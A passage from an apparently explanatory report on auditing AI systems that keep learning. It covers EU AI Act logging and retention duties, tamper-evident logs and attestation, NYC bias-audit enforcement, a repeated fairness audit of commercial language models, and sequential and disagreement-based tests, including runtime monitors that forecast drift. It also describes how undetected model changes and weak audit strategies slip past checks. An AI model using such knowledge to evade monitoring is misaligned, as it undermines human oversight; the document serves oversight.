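| What the recruiters did | Logs that help the employer monitor the tool | 6 months |

Tests are the best documented, because Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, calls for dated and signed test reports, including for pre-determined changes. The investigator may therefore find a signed report on April's version but no record of the woman's score.

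The requirements cover training data least well. Article 17 covers data operations performed "before and for the purpose of" putting a system on the market, so a provider could argue that it excludes the data the investigator wants, which are the decisions the tool learned from after release.

For most systems, the provider also decides what goes into the logs. The Act sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. A similar list for hiring tools would have helped the investigator a lot, though the biometric list doesn't include the system's version either.

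Missing logs would matter less if the tool were frozen, because the woman still has her CV and the provider could run it through the same model under the same settings. When the tool keeps learning, the documents and the logs are useful only together.

### Finding a substantial modification in the logs

Article 12 requires logging that helps identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, an unplanned change that calls for a new conformity assessment. A list of scores does this poorly because no one can tell from a single score that the tool has changed, and a gradual shift becomes visible only when someone compares many scores over a long period.

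The provider should therefore log each update separately. A useful entry would identify the old and new versions and the data used. It would also give the new version's test results alongside those from the first assessment, and flag any result outside the limits the provider had set.

Six months of logs can also cover only part of a gradual change in a tool's behaviour. If the gap between men's and women's average scores widened steadily over a year, the last 26 weeks of logs would show only half of the change. The provider can avoid this with little extra work by copying the summary figures for each version into the technical documentation it already has to keep.

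### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

In the woman's case, the logs from April could have been deleted in October, two months before she complained. Six months is only a minimum. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for a hiring tool that arguably means at least as long as a rejected applicant can still sue. But an applicant who argues that the logs should have been kept longer can rely only on the word "appropriate", which is less definite than the six-month figure a company can cite for deleting them.

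Other rules set longer retention periods, such as South Korea's five years for high-impact AI. Under the EU's AI Act, banks and other financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so a person refused a loan may have better evidence than a job applicant who was refused an interview.

Another weakness is that the ten-year period runs from the tool's release, not from each update. If the tool is still learning in 2037, the provider has to keep documents about that year's versions only until January 2038. The provider must also keep the documentation up to date, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to save the text it replaces. By December, a provider that edits one file every week could have no description of the tool as it was in April.

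Even when the records exist, the woman can't demand them under these articles. Under Article 21, a competent authority can request the documentation and any logs the provider controls. She has to rely on the authority requesting them, the company's explanation of the decision, or her separate right under data protection law to see her own data.

### Saving the version that ran

The easiest improvement is to attach a version identifier to every response. A cryptographic hash works well. It is a short code, about 32 bytes long, that a program computes from every bit of a file, so changing a single weight produces a different hash. If the tool also stores notes, it needs hashes for the notes and settings as well, because two recruiters could be using the same weights with different notes. Identifiers would also reveal changes that a provider hadn't announced.

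A hash can't recreate the file, however. If the provider has overwritten April's weights, the investigator will know exactly which version is missing.

The provider therefore has to save copies, and the storage needed depends on the size of the model and how often it changes. A hiring model with a billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes, so ten years of weekly versions come to about 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a model with a trillion parameters of one byte each were updated every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does with its model, the copies would fill about 1.75 petabytes a year. Saving only the differences between versions can take much less space when each update is small. Each extra copy could also be stolen.

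The model's weights alone may not be enough to reproduce a decision. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends also recording the inputs, the data passed between intermediate steps, and the settings that control randomness, such as the seed (the starting number from which a program generates its random choices).

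This is manageable for a tool that scores CVs but much harder for an agent. The AEPD explains that a small delay in an outside service can change the steps an agent takes, and that nobody can predict the result without strict control of the agent's sources, versions and memory. If the agent looked up the applicant online in April, the page may have changed by December, so the agent would have to save what it read.

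Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues also note in *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) that an agent can take different routes from the same starting state. They conclude that testers should describe how much variation is acceptable as well as check for exact repetition. An investigator could likewise run the saved version 1,000 times and report how often it rejected her. That would be weaker evidence than an exact replay, but much stronger than a single run that happened to give a different answer.

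For the training data, the provider needs *data lineage*, a record of where each item came from, who changed it and when, and where it went next. With good lineage, the investigator could list the recruiters' decisions that went into April's version and check how many of them rejected people with career gaps. The AEPD considers such records more valuable when more parties handle the data, which is also when they take the most work to keep. Lineage shows what the model trained on, but not how much any one decision changed the weights.

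### Showing that the records are genuine

The provider holds most of this evidence and has a reason to alter it in its own favor once a complaint arrives. A tamper-evident log makes such changes harder to hide. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so if the provider changed April's score in November, the next entry would no longer match. The provider could recalculate every later entry to hide the change, so it should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, every day. This takes very little computation. But the log can't reveal entries that were false when written or events that the software never recorded.

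Hardware attestation offers evidence that the version named in the log produced the score. A protected part of the processor computes a hash of the software and weights as it loads them, then signs the hash with a key that the chip maker built in. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the saved version.

This requires suitable chips and trust in their maker. Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to extract the key, and the company under investigation may own the machine. A measurement taken at start-up goes out of date when the weights change, so a service like CLaaS, which loads new weights while running, would need a new measurement after every update.

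The provider could use a cryptographic proof instead of relying on the chip. It would publish a hash of the weights in April, then prove that those weights give this CV 41 points, without revealing the weights. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so proving every response from a large model would be very expensive. A provider could limit proofs to disputed decisions, as long as it still had the weights and the CV.

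Both methods establish which model ran. Neither shows that it was fair.

### What the European standards settle so far

The Act doesn't specify how much of this is enough. EU product law leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to use these standards, but those that do get a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume their systems meet the requirements the standards cover unless there is evidence otherwise.

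The presumption begins only when the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal. Before that, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

One standard has reached that stage. EN 18286, on quality management, came out in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its citation to 14 October. The standard changes rather little for the rejected applicant, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the announcement from the standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, declares that it "changes everything". It covers how a provider organises its governance, life-cycle control and documentation, so a provider could follow it carefully and still have logs that don't link her score to a version.

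The law is also unclear about whether the presumption covers the quality management duty. Article 40(1) applies it to the requirements for the system itself, which are in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but that duty is in Section 3. Article 40(2), as amended in July, refers to a presumption for both sections. Providers can probably rely on EN 18286, since the Commission has cited it.

The most relevant standard is prEN 18229-1 ("pr" marks a draft). In January 2026 it was a working document on logging, transparency and human oversight, according to Nannini and colleagues. The title of the version that went out for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), mentions logging but not transparency or human oversight. Its contents include storage and retention, the protection and privacy of logs, events that indicate a possible substantial modification, and "continual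 reassessment of events to log". The last item is promising for systems that keep learning, because the events worth recording may change as the system does.

The draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international logging standard. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in logs. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, but stressed that neither standard was finished.

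Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies had hoped to finish six of the most delayed draft standards for the AI Act by the end of 2026. Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards come too late or it finds them inadequate.

The standards drafters also have little tested advice to draw on about what evidence to require for changing systems. Of the 262 papers on validating agents that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 about whether a system remains valid over time. One person screened the papers, and the counts measure the amount of published research, not its quality.

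### Records that someone may want deleted

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, so companies cannot always keep everything an investigator would like. The AEPD applies this right both to an agent's logs and to the working memory the agent uses to do its job. The agent's design must allow people to see, correct and erase their data in either place.

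According to the AEPD, logs let auditors trace and repeat decisions, but they can also be used to watch staff or end up as training data. These risks are greater when one language model serves several parts of an organisation, because its logs collect information about everyone. The AEPD therefore suggests that a shared model record only where requests came from and what type they were, while each task keeps the content in its own log.

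For the hiring tool, the recruitment log would then hold the CV and score, and the model supplier's log would hold little more than a request number. This is sensible, and it needn't hinder the investigator as long as both logs contain the same request number and one of them records the model version.

The guidance also recommends strict retention periods and the removal of unused or outdated memories, which could hinder an investigation. Suppose a recruitment agent had a note in April that gaps in employment were a bad sign, and a routine clean-up deleted it in June. This would help later applicants, but would also remove the best evidence of why the agent rejected the woman. The AEPD also wants organisations to be able to repeat decisions, and lets each one set retention periods that suit its needs. The company could satisfy both aims by removing the note from working memory and keeping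 a dated copy in a restricted archive. Separating memory by case, as the AEPD suggests, would limit how much information about other applicants the archive contained.

In May, before she suspected anything, the woman might also have asked the company to erase her data. The company can refuse while another law requires it to keep the data or while it needs them for legal claims. For the first six months, it could rely on the AI Act's minimum retention period, unless data protection law provides otherwise. After that, it could defend either deleting the log or keeping it. She could also have asked the company to keep data she needed for a claim, but only if she had known in time that she might have one.

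A company can erase personal data without breaking a tamper-evident log if it plans for this. The log should contain only a hash computed from a person's CV and a secret random number, with the CV and the number stored elsewhere. Deleting both leaves the log intact and makes the remaining hash practically impossible to connect to that person.

Weights are a much bigger problem because, if the tool trained on her rejection, every later version the provider saved may contain a trace of it, even after the company deletes her CV. Lineage records would identify those versions, but deleting the versions would destroy evidence about everyone else they scored. The AEPD's guidance doesn't settle this, because it doesn't cover the development of language models and assumes that agents learn through memory, without retraining.

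A provider can reduce the conflict by separating its records. Version identifiers, settings, test results and approvals contain little personal data, so the provider can keep them for the full ten years or longer. It can store CVs and scores under code numbers instead of names, and delete them sooner, once applicants can no longer bring a claim.

The provider could also run the same set of fictitious CVs through every version and save the scores. Even if the woman's log was gone, an investigator could then compare the April version's scores for pairs of CVs that were identical except for a two-year gap. This couldn't explain her 41 points, but it would show whether that version marked people down for such gaps.

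## How long does an audit result stay true?

An audit result stays true until the system changes in a way that affects what the auditor measured, and nobody can say in general how long that takes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated a fairness audit of four commercial language models after a year. Three were no longer available, and the fourth showed a different pattern of bias under the same name. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for a year, but the city has done little to check whether they renew it.

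### The same audit a year later

Facchini asked language models to act as venture capitalists. Each request contained a short start-up pitch and the founder's name and university, and the model replied whether it would invest and how much. For any one pitch, only the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names each suggested a man or a woman from one of six origin groups. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. A model judged every combination of name and university 25 times, which took 5,400 calls.

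The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Facchini repeated the audit exactly a year later and again five weeks after that, adding newer models and one from Anthropic. The three rounds used 248,400 calls over 13 months. Of the original four models, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 identifier, which includes a date marking a fixed version. It received byte-for-byte identical requests in both Septembers.

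GPT-4.1 favoured founders from elite universities in both 2025 and 2026, but the effect fell from *d* = 0.47 to *d* = 0.37. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual amounts vary. Elite founders received €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026, when a typical investment was a little under €120,000. A *d* of 0.47 means that a randomly chosen elite founder would get more than a randomly chosen non-elite one about 63% of the time, compared with about 60% for a *d* of 0.37 and 50% if there were no effect.

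Some other effects changed more. In 2025, founders with French names received more than those with white American names (d = 0.30), but a year later the difference had disappeared (d = 0.00). The penalty shrank by 60% for founders who had studied in China and by 79% for those who had studied in Britain.

Taken together, the nine effects in the audit differed between the two years (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, differences at least this large would appear in about one comparison in 200.

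### How strong is the evidence?

No change in any single effect passes Facchini's strictest test. If every call counts as separate evidence, the drop in the elite effect and the loss of the French premium are both statistically significant. The strictest test checks whether a change would also hold for names outside the 36, and it corrects for the higher chance of a false alarm when nine effects are tested at once. The p-value is then 0.131 for the French premium and 0.585 for the elite effect, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The case for a change therefore rests mainly on the joint test. Joint tests like this one tend to produce p-values that are too small when they depend on few groups, and this one depends on only 36 names.

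The third round makes chance a less likely explanation. After five weeks the elite effect was 0.38, almost the same as in September, and the French premium was 0.07. For both, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. But one repeat gives only a rough idea of how much a model varies from run to run.

The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or served a different model under the same name, and Facchini can't tell which from the answers. In 2025, Facchini's software didn't record which model the server reported using, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 answered is the saved code that requested it.

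None of these models learned from the calls. Each request started afresh, and any change in the models came from their providers. The study is therefore about how an audit of a supposedly frozen model goes out of date. A hiring tool that retrains every week can change in the same ways and also through its own learning, so its audit results probably won't stay true for longer, but Facchini didn't test such a system.

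Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the tests showed a change in the models' behaviour, but not necessarily a loss of ability. Every number in the original test of prime numbers was prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" appeared to have got worse at mathematics. The coding test also failed working programs if the model had put formatting marks around them.

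The comparison still matters here because a change in behaviour is enough to put an old audit in doubt. But Facchini cites a later comparison in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers on 18 biases in managerial decisions.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model but runs it differently, for example by adding a safety filter or changing the default settings. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Facchini audited Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 September 2026, and since 8 October, 24 days later, Google has redirected requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

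Product drift also explains what happened to the other three models from 2025. On 14 May 2026, Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, withdrew it from the service Facchini used. Mistral retired its model on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

The notice periods that providers state for generally available models range from none to six months:

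| Company | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for the audited model |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Published only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Facchini could compare stated notice with actual notice for only two companies, OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half the notice they had stated. No public contract promises a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model. The notice periods appear in documentation, which the companies can edit. Large customers may negotiate better terms privately.

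Facchini stresses that all of these periods are shorter than the year between the two audits. That is a demanding standard, because a customer only needs enough notice to audit the replacement before switching to it. Three months may well be enough, but three days is not.

Version drift is harder to plan for because it usually has no announced date. OpenAI warns in its documentation that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter the output of the same model, but customers still don't know when to test again. The version identifiers discussed earlier would help only if they also covered filters and settings.

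### A bias can outlive the evidence for it

Founders from elite universities did better in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers and 13 months, but the size of the effect ranged from d = 0.17 to d = 0.88. When Facchini tried six different pitches on six models, the effect held in 33 of the 36 combinations.

Facchini concludes that a bias can persist across a whole class of models, perhaps because they learn from similar data, but that the evidence for it holds only for the particular model an auditor tested. DeepSeek's models are the clearest example. The 2025 model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund elite founders than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor reduced the difference in amounts to about €9,000 but was 33 points more likely to fund elite founders than others, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would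 have reported an improvement.

How quickly an audit result expires therefore depends partly on how precise it is. The finding that a model favours elite graduates would have remained true of every replacement in the study, but the finding that it gives them €17,000 more was out of date for GPT-4.1 within a year. A regulator that sets a numerical limit needs the more precise kind of finding.

Other biases may not persist as the elite effect did. In the same audit, the premium for French names did not last. Facchini chose the elite effect because it was large and appeared in all the models, and developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data.

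Facchini suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, which would produce evidence that is still useful after one model replaces another. Regulators could use that evidence to decide what to look for. An employer would still have to test the model it uses, because a bias that is small in one version can be several times larger in another.

### New York City's one-year audits

The bias audit required by New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the main example of an AI audit with a fixed expiry date. The law bars employers in the city from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* what the auditor has to calculate.

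For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, grouping applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get its *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

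US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.5. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The law also applies only to tools that replace or "substantially assist" human decisions. A tool qualifies, for example, if its score counts for more than any other criterion. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool qualifies, so two companies could use the same software and only one might need an audit.

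### Did employers comply?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because they may not have used an automated hiring tool or may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. The paper's title refers to an outsider's inability to tell a breach from an exemption.

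The evidence on renewal is also discouraging. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, published by November 2024. They found 25 reports from 2023, but a corresponding 2024 report for only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or put the new report somewhere hard to find.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. They also tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached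 the department.

Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department didn't routinely check the dates of audits or whether employers had renewed them. A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce, but only if someone checks it. The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including one to monitor the yearly requirement, but declined to investigate all the potential violations.

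Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis unit, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But other places aren't necessarily copying the yearly audit. Connecticut's new law, which starts in October 2027, requires employers to give notice of such tools but not to audit them for bias, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

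### What yearly renewal misses

Even with perfect compliance, audit results would lag well behind a tool that keeps learning. Suppose an auditor uses all the applications from 2026, finishes in January 2027 and delivers a report that is valid for a year. In December 2027 the employer will still be relying on data one to two years old. If the tool retrains every week, it will have changed about 50 times since the newest of those applications.

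The data can be even older. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let auditors leave out certain periods as long as the employer discloses the gap. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 reports that appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Renewing an audit with old data resets its expiry date but provides no evidence about the current tool.

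A year of data also mixes many versions of the tool. For example, the tool might select 50% of men all year, while the share of women it selects falls steadily from 47.5% in January to 32.5% in December. If similar numbers of women apply each month, the average for women is 40% and the published impact ratio is 0.80, but the ratio for the version in use in December is only 0.65.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This is reasonable if every employer runs the same frozen software. But if each employer's copy learns from its own recruiters, the average may not describe any of the copies, and an employer can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data.

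Readers also can't easily compare one year's results with the next. The audits lacked version numbers, so Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether a different impact ratio came from a change in the tool or in the applicants. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws require a public archive, a version number and the dates of the data.

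### Expiry dates or triggers?

Facchini argues that changes to the model, rather than a fixed schedule, should trigger a new audit. An announced retirement, a redirect or a new version identifier would each require one. Under this rule, a company that had audited Gemini 3.7 Flash in September would have had to audit its replacement in October, whereas a yearly rule could have let it wait until the following September.

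A change can trigger a new audit only if someone notices it, and Facchini's data show how hard that can be. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders more strongly in October 2026 than in September (d rose from 0.71 to 0.88). This change passed the strict test, but the model's name and the version label in its responses stayed the same. With only one repeat, Facchini can't rule out ordinary variation between runs. If the change was real, no announcement or identifier would have triggered a new audit. The same is true of GPT-4.1's change over the year.

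Triggers for a new audit also depend on the provider reporting changes to its tool, and it may lose customers if each change makes them pay for an audit. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who usually lease their tools. The Washington Legal Foundation's paper advises employers to sign contracts that require providers to notify them of changes. A law could require this notice, so that small employers wouldn't have to bargain for it.

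A tool that retrains every week raises the same difficulty as the G7's transparency reports. If every version counted, it would need 52 audits a year, but if only significant changes counted, it might need none. Weekly audits would also have too few real applicants to give a precise result. With 100 men and 100 women a week and the selection rates of 50% and 40% used above, the measured impact ratio of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 1.1.

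A fixed date avoids most of these arguments. Anyone can check it, and it applies even if a provider hides a change or doesn't notice one. It also covers changes outside the software, such as a new mix of applicants. But the same interval is too long for a tool that changes every week and may be needlessly short for one that hasn't changed.

The two approaches work better together. A law could set a maximum age for every audit and end its validity earlier if the provider replaces the model or alters how it learns. A measurement should trigger a new audit when a change is not announced. The provider or employer could test the system each week with the fictitious CVs suggested earlier as a record of each version, and order a full audit if the results moved outside a limit set in advance. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues more broadly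 for monitoring systems continuously after release and estimating the risk that they have broken a requirement. However, repeating a statistical test frequently produces false alarms.

Weekly results would also help regulators choose the maximum age. If a tool's impact ratio is 0.90, the limit is 0.80 and the ratio has never fallen by more than 0.01 a week, the result should hold for about ten weeks. A tool that started at 0.82 would need another audit after two. This estimate assumes the tool won't start changing faster than before, so it isn't useful when a provider replaces the whole model at once.

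## How can auditors test a system that keeps changing?

Auditors can't thoroughly test every version of a system that changes every few hours, but they can learn much more from the tests they run. Some statistical tests stay valid no matter how often anyone looks at the results, and a method from September 2026 needs human checks only where the old and new versions disagree. Evaluators could also put a system through months of simulated use before release. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from replayed data and laboratory experiments. Outsiders have monitored live services on a large scale, but only to detect whether a model had changed, not to assess whether the change did any harm.

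### The cost of testing every version

A provider that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does with its coding model, would release 1,752 versions a year. If an auditor tested each one for a decline, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the tests would wrongly flag about 88 versions even if none had worsened. Staff who had looked into dozens of false alarms might well ignore a real one.

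Ruling out rare failures takes many test cases. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 cases. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free cases per version, or about 5.3 million a year for all 1,752 versions. Checking them at one minute each would keep about 50 people busy full time. For 95% confidence in all the versions at once, rather than in each separately, the auditor would need about 10,500 failure-free cases per version.

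Software can score some of these cases automatically, but Chan considers current evaluation methods too expensive to run continually (*What happens after we solve continual learning?*).

### Betting against the provider's claim

An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of cases in advance. An auditor who keeps checking the p-value, and stops as soon as it falls below the threshold, will eventually reject even a good system. Sequential tests avoid this problem, and *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) explains them as a series of bets.

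Suppose a provider claims that its software for sorting hospital referrals gets at most 10% of them wrong. The auditor starts with one imaginary euro and bets against the claim. Every error doubles the auditor's money, and every correct answer multiplies it by 8/9. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average.

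By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the auditor's money *ever* reaches 1/α euros is at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor therefore rejects the claim on reaching 20 euros. The limit holds because a fair game can't increase the players' money on average. If 1,000 auditors each start with one euro and stop at 20, they have 1,000 euros between them, so on average at most 50 of them can reach 20.

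After 20 referrals with 7 errors, the auditor has 2⁷ × (8/9)¹³ ≈ 27.7 euros and can reject the claim. With 6 errors the total is only about 12 euros, but the auditor can keep testing. If the software gets 20% of referrals wrong, reaching 20 euros takes roughly 70 to 80 referrals on average. The auditor can also change the size of the bets during the test, as long as they set each bet before seeing its result.

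The game stays fair when the software changes, provided every version meets the 10% limit. This is its most useful property for a system that keeps learning, because the auditor can run one test across all 1,752 versions with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm during the year.

An alarm then shows that some version broke the limit, but not which one. A long good period also uses up the auditor's money. After 200 referrals with 10 errors, less than a millionth of a euro is left, so a later decline would take a long time to detect. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by dividing the starting money among many tests that begin at different times, so that a good period never uses up all of it.

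Betting doesn't reduce the number of test cases needed to rule out rare failures. An auditor who bets everything on each case succeeding still needs 2,995 successes in a row to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. Betting does reduce testing when a system is clearly bad, because the auditor can stop early.

Sequential tests also let auditors search for a system's weak points. Zhou and colleagues tested this on software that extracts information such as housing problems or drug use from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate experiment with simulated faults, an auditor given the location of the fault could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 cases.

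However, the audits used clinical notes that people had already labelled, rather than a running service. Auditors with a poor search strategy also often passed systems that had a known fault. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor is good enough to find any fault that exists, which is hard to establish in practice.

### Checking only where versions disagree

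Sequential tests still need correct answers, which people often have to supply. DISCERN, the September 2026 method, reduces that work by comparing each new version with the one it would replace. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) starts from the observation that if both versions give the same answer to a case, that case can't make one better than the other, whatever the right answer is.

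An update can't raise a system's error rate by more than the share of cases on which the old and new versions disagree. If two versions of the referral software disagree on 0.5% of patients, the new one's error rate can be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the old one's, and auditors can establish this without reading any patient's file.

The method works like this:

1. Both versions process the same incoming cases, but only the old version's answers count.
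2. The software tracks how often they disagree. If it can establish that ρ is below the provider's tolerance, say one percentage point, it certifies the update without any human labels.
3. If the versions disagree more often, people find the correct answer for a random sample of the disagreements. The calculation gives each sampled case extra weight to stand for those nobody checked.
4. The software certifies the update once it can establish that Δ is below the tolerance, or raises an alarm once it can establish that the new version is worse.

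With a 5% error budget, there is at least a 95% chance that the method never gives a false verdict, however often the provider checks the results. An AI model can help choose which disagreements people review. A bad choice wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result. But the guarantee no longer holds if the provider chooses cases because their outcomes looked bad, for example by adding a referral to the sample after a patient complains.

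When the share of cases on which two versions disagree, ρ, is clearly larger than the tolerance ε, an auditor who knows where they disagree needs a number of labels that grows with ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for an auditor who doesn't. In theory, if the versions disagree on 5% of cases, the first auditor needs about a twentieth as many labels as the second. Balachandran also proves that no method with the same guarantee can make the number of labels grow more slowly, apart from logarithmic factors.

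The experiments replayed stored data through 785 pairs of old and new models. Most sorted text, documents or images into categories, and 70 pairs were language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The correct answers were already known, so Balachandran could check the method's verdicts. In the main experiment, the method caught 651 of 660 updates that raised the error rate by at least two points, and raised no alarms in 2,406 runs where the update was harmless. With a one-point tolerance, 56% of the acceptable updates needed no labels. Those with more disagreement between the old and new models needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case.

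These results are strong for systems that choose from a fixed list of answers. The method is much less useful for a chatbot or for Cursor's coding model, because two versions seldom write identical text, and even one version may give different answers to the same question. Balachandran doesn't claim that the guarantee covers open-ended answers that a judge has to score.

Certifying an update without labels also takes many cases. In a pilot experiment with a two-point tolerance, 98% of harmless updates were certified within 20,000 cases. A busy online service might see that many in minutes, but an employer with 300 applicants a week would need more than a year to reach that number.

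When the incoming cases changed in abrupt bursts, the method's 95% interval missed the true average in about 16% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced this to 6.5%.

### An error budget for a lifetime of updates

If every update had its own 5% chance of a false verdict, at least one false verdict would soon be almost certain. Balachandran therefore divides a single 5% chance among all future updates, giving update number *k* a share proportional to 1/*k*². The first update gets about 3%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%.

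Update 1,752 gets a share of about one in 100 million. It needs only between four and five times as many labels as the first update, because the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the required confidence.

This budget rules out only losses larger than the tolerance. Smaller losses still pass and can add up to a slow decline called bio-creep, which Balachandran says the budget prevents. The provider would therefore also have to compare each version with a fixed reference version, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. Their outputs will differ more as the system learns, so this comparison will need more labels over time.

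### Simulated histories and forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating a system's trajectories, meaning the paths its behaviour can take as it learns. The aim is to find out where the system is heading, which auditors can't do by comparing versions.

After turn *t* of session *s*, the internal state that governs a system's answers is *z*ₛ,ₜ. This state can contain billions of numbers, so evaluators work with a much shorter *behavioural profile*, *b*ₛ,ₜ. It covers the system's capabilities, such as how well it plans, and its propensities, such as how readily it refuses dangerous requests. The trajectory is the path this profile follows over time.

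Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories. For a recruitment assistant that takes notes, they might simulate six months with careful recruiters, prejudiced recruiters and someone trying to corrupt it. The simulated recruiters would react to the assistant's suggestions, so feedback loops could develop. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning, run a fixed set of tests and then let the history continue. They could then estimate how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how hard an attacker would have to work to cause it.

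After release, a monitor trained on these histories would forecast the profile *h* turns ahead, *b*ₛ,ₜ₊ₕ, from the current state and the expected inputs. It would also estimate the uncertainty of each forecast. If the monitor forecast a bad profile or its forecasts became unreliable, the provider could pause the learning or restore an earlier state.

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that two obstacles might be fundamental. The system could be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences in early experience lead to very different behaviour later and forecasts fail beyond a certain point. It could also have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that are hard for the system to leave. Every simulated history might end in a harmless attractor while a rare sequence of real events leads to a different one. No number of good simulations can rule out either problem, although a single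 example is enough to confirm it.

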